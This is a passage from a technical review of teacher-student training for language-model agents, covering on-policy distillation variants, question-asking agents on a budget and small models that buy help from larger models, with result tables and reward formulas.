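As in LLM4Teach, the teacher comments on the student's own episodes, including its mistakes. The drawback is that a competent teacher would rarely get into the same situations. If the student has spent ten turns carrying a plate around the bedroom, the teacher has to judge the next move after a history it would never have produced, and it may favour continuing the same pointless search. Even a sensible suggestion can be useless if the student can't follow it up. For example, opening the right cupboard achieves nothing if the student then walks away.

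Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Look Ahead Before You Distill*, measured how often a single teacher move helps. They took 1,000 failed episodes from three text environments, ALFWorld (a household game), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (a set of science tasks). In each episode they found the turn where teacher and student disagreed most, replaced the student's move with the teacher's, and let the student finish. The result improved in 31 per cent of episodes, compared with 6 per cent when they replaced a move at a random turn. But it got worse in 19 per cent of episodes in WebShop and ScienceWorld, where partial scores make a decline visible.

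FutureBridge-OPD tests the teacher's move before the student learns from it. It first picks the turn where the student's text has the lowest average signal. A token's signal is positive when the teacher rates the token more likely than the student does. The method then restores the environment to that turn and runs two continuations, one after the student's original move and one after the teacher's, with a frozen copy of the student playing the next three turns in each. It keeps the teacher's move as a training example only if the share of the student's tokens with a positive signal is higher after the teacher's move than after the student's.

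A move passes the test if it leads the student to behave more as the teacher would, which is a good sign only if the teacher knows how to do the task. The test doesn't use the task reward, but the method does need some recordings of successful episodes, because it builds on TCOD-B2F, a curriculum that starts the student near the end of a successful episode and moves the starting point earlier as training goes on.

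The table gives success rates for a student with 1.7 billion parameters and a teacher with 32 billion, both from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. The results after training are averages over three runs.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 7.5% | 31.0% | 2.0% |
| Teacher | 50.0% | 51.0% | 12.0% |
| Plain on-policy distillation | 21.5% | 31.7% | 2.0% |
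| TCOD-B2F | 35.0% | 40.3% | 6.7% |
| FutureBridge-OPD | 40.4% | 57.7% | 6.8% |

Plain distillation barely changed the student's success rate in WebShop or ScienceWorld. In ScienceWorld, however, it raised the average task score, which counts partial progress, from 6.4 to 22.2 out of 100. With FutureBridge-OPD, the student outperformed its teacher in WebShop, where the student learned short, direct routes to a purchase.

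It is less clear that looking ahead caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues tested the method with parts removed on a different pair of models, a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning.

| Success rate | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| TCOD-B2F | 68.6% | 63.3% |
| Teacher's move at a random turn | 62.3% | 60.3% |
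| Teacher's move at the worst turn, always kept | 71.9% | 64.3% |
| Full method | 74.1% | 66.3% |

Dropping the test lowered performance by about two points in each environment, which is within the variation between runs. Choosing the turn at random lowered it much more, and did worse than adding no teacher moves. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from finding the right turn. A weak effect from the test would not be surprising, because it compares only one continuation of each kind, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge makes it noisy. In their earlier analysis, a teacher's move raised the share of positive tokens from 25.5 to 28.2 per cent on average, and random variation over a few short turns could easily hide a difference that small.

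The test accepted 40 per cent of the proposed moves at the student's first turn, 19 per cent at the second and about 4 to 7 per cent on later turns. This fits the idea that a teacher's help becomes less useful as the student drifts. The extra play also slowed training. With the smaller student, each training step in ALFWorld took 417 seconds, compared with 296 for TCOD-B2F.

### Students far from their teacher

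A teacher that was trained differently from the student and reasons in another style can also be a poor guide from the first word. The signal can then penalise the student much more than it can reward it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the signal is at most $\ln(1/0.5) \approx 0.69$, because the teacher's probability can't exceed 1. The penalty has no such limit. If the teacher gives the same token a probability of 0.0001, the signal is $\ln(0.0001/0.5) \approx -8.5$.

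A penalty also gives the student very little information about what to write instead. When an update makes one token less likely, most of the freed probability goes to other tokens the student already favoured, and the teacher may rate those poorly too. With a vocabulary of about 151,000 tokens, finding the teacher's choice by elimination could take a very long time.

Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. It learned steadily from a larger model of the same family. When the teacher was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much stronger model that reasons differently, training broke down after about 100 steps. Scores fell, the updates became erratic and the answers kept getting longer.

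Their alternative, TGPO, asks the teacher a different question. At each point in the student's text, the teacher supplies the token it would have written next, $y^T_t$, and the student learns to make that token more likely by minimising

$$-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta\big(y^T_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\big)$$

where $x$ is the problem and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. TGPO combines this with reinforcement learning from a program that checks the final answer. The student writes several answers to each problem, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The teacher's influence falls to zero by step 200.

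The next table shows average scores for a 7-billion-parameter student with the same distant teacher.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Log-probability signal alone | 25.7 | 18.4 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (GRPO++) | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for differing from the teacher (KDRL) | 41.7 | 53.6 |
| TGPO | 45.6 | 56.8 |

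In mathematics, adding the distant teacher in the usual way gave slightly worse results than having no teacher. With TGPO, the same teacher helped modestly. When Liu and colleagues kept the teacher's weight constant, the mathematics score was 44.1, so phasing the teacher out accounted for a good part of the gain, much as in LLM4Teach.

The teacher's single most likely token was enough. In a shorter comparison, using its 100 most likely tokens gave an accuracy of 0.341, compared with 0.336 for the single token. A designer therefore doesn't need the teacher's full probabilities, but this helps less with a commercial model that only returns text, because getting its next token at every point of a 1,000-token answer would take 1,000 separate queries.

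### When the teacher and the reward disagree

If a program can check the final answer, the student gets feedback from both the program and the teacher, and the two can disagree. The student may reach the right answer by a route to which the teacher assigns low probability, or fail while writing exactly what the teacher would have written.

*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward to judge whether an answer is good and the teacher only to divide the credit among its tokens. In an answer that scores above the group's average, each token's share depends on the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. The method limits extreme ratios, then divides them all by their geometric mean, so that slightly low teacher probabilities across the whole answer don't weaken the reward. For example, if a correct two-token answer has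 ratios of 3 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.55, so without the limits the tokens' weights would be 5.5 and 0.18.

Every token in a below-average answer has a weight of 1, because the teacher's weights would put the largest penalties on the tokens the teacher rates highest. Applying the teacher's weights to these answers as well cut the average score of a 4-billion-parameter student from 59.0 to 50.2.

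The full method beat reinforcement learning alone by 1.6 points for that student, whose teacher came from the same family, and by 3.1 points (40.0 against 36.9) for a 1.5-billion-parameter student from another family. Plain distillation scored lower than reinforcement learning alone for both students. With plain distillation, the students improved quickly at first, then levelled off.

However, multiplying the credit for tokens the student has written can't point it to a token it never tries. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GIFT*, keep the teacher's full advice and filter it token by token. Their teacher is the same model as the student, but with extra information such as a reference solution. For each token, the system compares two gradients, which describe how the reward and the teacher would each change the student's preferences at that point. Call the reward's gradient $r$ and the teacher's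 $d$. The method splits $d$ into a part along $r$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$a=\frac{d\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert},\qquad b=\Big\lVert\, d-a\,\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}\Big\rVert$$

If $a$ is negative, the teacher's advice opposes the reward, and the token's score is $a$. Otherwise the score is $b$, which measures how much the advice adds beyond the reward.

A student model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three tokens in its vocabulary. If it writes the first token and the answer is correct, the reward favours that token.

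| Teacher's probabilities | $a$ | $b$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | −0.41 | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The first teacher's advice favours a different token, which conflicts with the reward. The second teacher's advice matches the reward exactly and adds nothing. The third teacher's advice agrees with the reward and also rules out the last token, so it ranks highest. If the answer had been wrong, $r$ would point the other way, and the first teacher's advice would count as help.

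In GIFT, the student first learns from the teacher at every token, then from a shrinking share of the highest-scoring tokens, and finally from none. Tokens where the teacher's advice conflicts with the reward are dropped first, but they aren't banned outright. A token scores zero if the reward gives no direction, for example because every answer in the group was correct.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, GIFT averaged 79.0 per cent on three mathematics competitions. Reinforcement learning alone reached 76.6 per cent, no better than the untrained student. Using the teacher at every token gave 77.5 per cent, using it at random tokens gave 77.2, and a version that strictly excluded conflicts gave 77.7. Keeping every token but gradually lowering the teacher's weight, which is closer to LLM4Teach's method, scored 2.9 points lower than GIFT.

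These gaps are small for tests of this size. GIFT's whole lead over using every token comes from one competition, AIME 2025, where it scored 71.1 per cent against 66.4. That competition has 30 problems, so the difference is about one and a half problems. The filter also favours the reward whenever the reward and the advice disagree. This makes sense when a program checks a numerical answer, but if a language-model judge supplied the reward and approved a wrong answer, GIFT would give the lowest priority to the advice that could correct the mistake.

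### Questions within a budget

In all of these methods the teacher comments on whatever the student writes. A student that can write its own questions could instead ask for the one fact it lacks. In Ask-to-Act, the household task from *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, a user asks a robot to bring "the cup" when there are several. The robot's policy is a half-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images. At each step it outputs either one of 116 skills or a yes-or-no question about the object's appearance, place or size.

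A reward for success alone taught it nothing, and its success rate stayed at zero. The training system therefore gives Llama 3 a full description of each scene, including which cup the user wants, and has it list the necessary subgoals and every efficient sequence of questions. This happens before training, so the 50 million steps that follow need no further queries. The reward at each step is

$$r_t=10\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{success}}+2.5\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{subgoal}}+\tfrac1K\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{useful question}}-0.05\cdot\mathbf{1}_{\text{over budget}}-0.01$$

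where $K$ is the smallest number of questions that would identify the object. By default the budget is also $K$.

The agents faced new scenes and, in a harder test, new tasks that could require more questions than any training task. In the table, "Questions" means the number of questions asked per necessary question.

| Agent | New scenes: success | Questions | New tasks: success | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
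| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 1.9 | 19.8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with text about what it has seen, and examples | 61.8% | 3.2 | 49.2% | 2.2 |
| Small model copying demonstrations | 48.2% | 1.5 | 34.1% | 0.8 |
| Small model rewarded for subgoals but not questions | 34.9% | 3.8 | 16.5% | 2.9 |
| Small model with the full reward | 89.8% | 2.6 | 65.2% | 2.5 |

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one would probably do much better, so the comparison between rewards is more informative than the comparison with GPT-4o. When trained without a reward for useful questions, the small model asked more questions but succeeded far less often, so it had learned to ask questions without learning which ones were useful.

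With the full reward, it still asked two and a half times as many questions as necessary, which the reward formula can explain. Each question over the budget reduces the reward by 0.05, plus 0.01 for the step, while success adds 10. Ignoring discounting and the other rewards, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points, so the budget only weakly discourages extra questions.

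The researchers also trained separate policies with budgets of $K$, $K+1$, $K+2$ and $K+4$ questions. Success rose with the budget, and so did the ratio of questions asked to questions needed. Only some users would rather answer four extra questions than receive the wrong cup, so neither end of this range suits everyone. But the designer has to choose the budget before training, since each budget needed its own policy.

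### What a small model will pay to know

The price of querying another language model is easier to measure than the burden of questioning a user. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models to request paid help from other models on difficult questions in mathematics, science and medicine. While working on a problem, the small model can write a short question and choose one of three DeepSeek models to answer it. A full-length answer from the most expensive costs about 55 times as much as one from the cheapest. The DeepSeek model isn't shown the original problem, and the system rejects questions that copy too much of it, so the small model has to work out what it is missing.

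Training began with just 95 cases in which a single answer had rescued a failing attempt. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\big(1-\lambda\,\hat C\big)$$

where $\hat C$ is the cost of the attempt, scaled so that the cheapest of eight attempts at the same problem has a cost of 0 and the dearest 1. Unlike When2Ask's penalty, which covers only wasted queries, this cost includes every query and the model's own reasoning, so a query can pay for itself by replacing a long derivation. Wrong answers earn zero however cheap they are, which prevents the model from learning to save money by failing quickly.

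The resulting model, FlyBy-4B, learned to ask several questions in one attempt, although its first examples each contained only one question. The test had 1,158 problems that the original 4-billion-parameter model usually failed. Costs are in thousandths of a dollar for eight attempts.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.8% | 21.2% | 10.6 |
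| Qwen3-4B with one query at the start | 14.0% | 34.1% | 8.6 |
| FlyBy-4B | 16.9% | 46.0% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 41.6% | 20.4 |

With eight attempts, FlyBy-4B beat a model more than three times its size at about a third of the cost, but the larger model was clearly better on a single attempt.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether FlyBy-4B sends queries at useful moments. They stopped it whenever it was about to send one, then either let it send the query or made it continue reasoning. Sending the query raised its chance of solving the problem by 5.3 percentage points on average, while further reasoning made essentially no difference. The queries therefore helped when the model sent them, but this doesn't show that the same queries would have helped less at other times. The agent with one query at the start isn't a fair control for timing, because it wasn't trained to send queries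 and could send only one.

The learned policy also worked with a different adviser. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced the DeepSeek models, the policy solved 43.2 per cent of the problems in eight attempts without retraining. The uncertainty thresholds that Monteiro and colleagues tuned for FrozenLake varied much more between advisers.

The price $\lambda$ needed some care. Lee and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. At the lowest price, the model drifted towards the more expensive advisers. At the highest, training sometimes discouraged attempts that had used queries and reached the right answer. This happens because the model learns from the difference between an attempt's reward and the average for its group of eight. Suppose seven attempts are correct, six of them at the minimum cost and one at the maximum:

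| Price $\lambda$ | Reward for the expensive correct attempt | Group average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.8625 | +0.0375 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In this group, the sign changes when the penalty exceeds one seventh (about 0.14), and the model then learns to avoid an attempt that solved the problem.

Lee and colleagues conclude that too high a query penalty can suppress useful queries, and they use 0.1 in their main experiments. They don't compare accuracy at the three penalties they tried, so the size of the harm is unknown. It may be limited, because a correct attempt with a high penalty is most likely to earn less than the average reward on problems that the model usually solves with a low penalty anyway. If only two of the eight attempts were correct, one with a low penalty and one with a high penalty, the second would still earn 0.8 against an average of 0.225,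 so training would still encourage the model to query.
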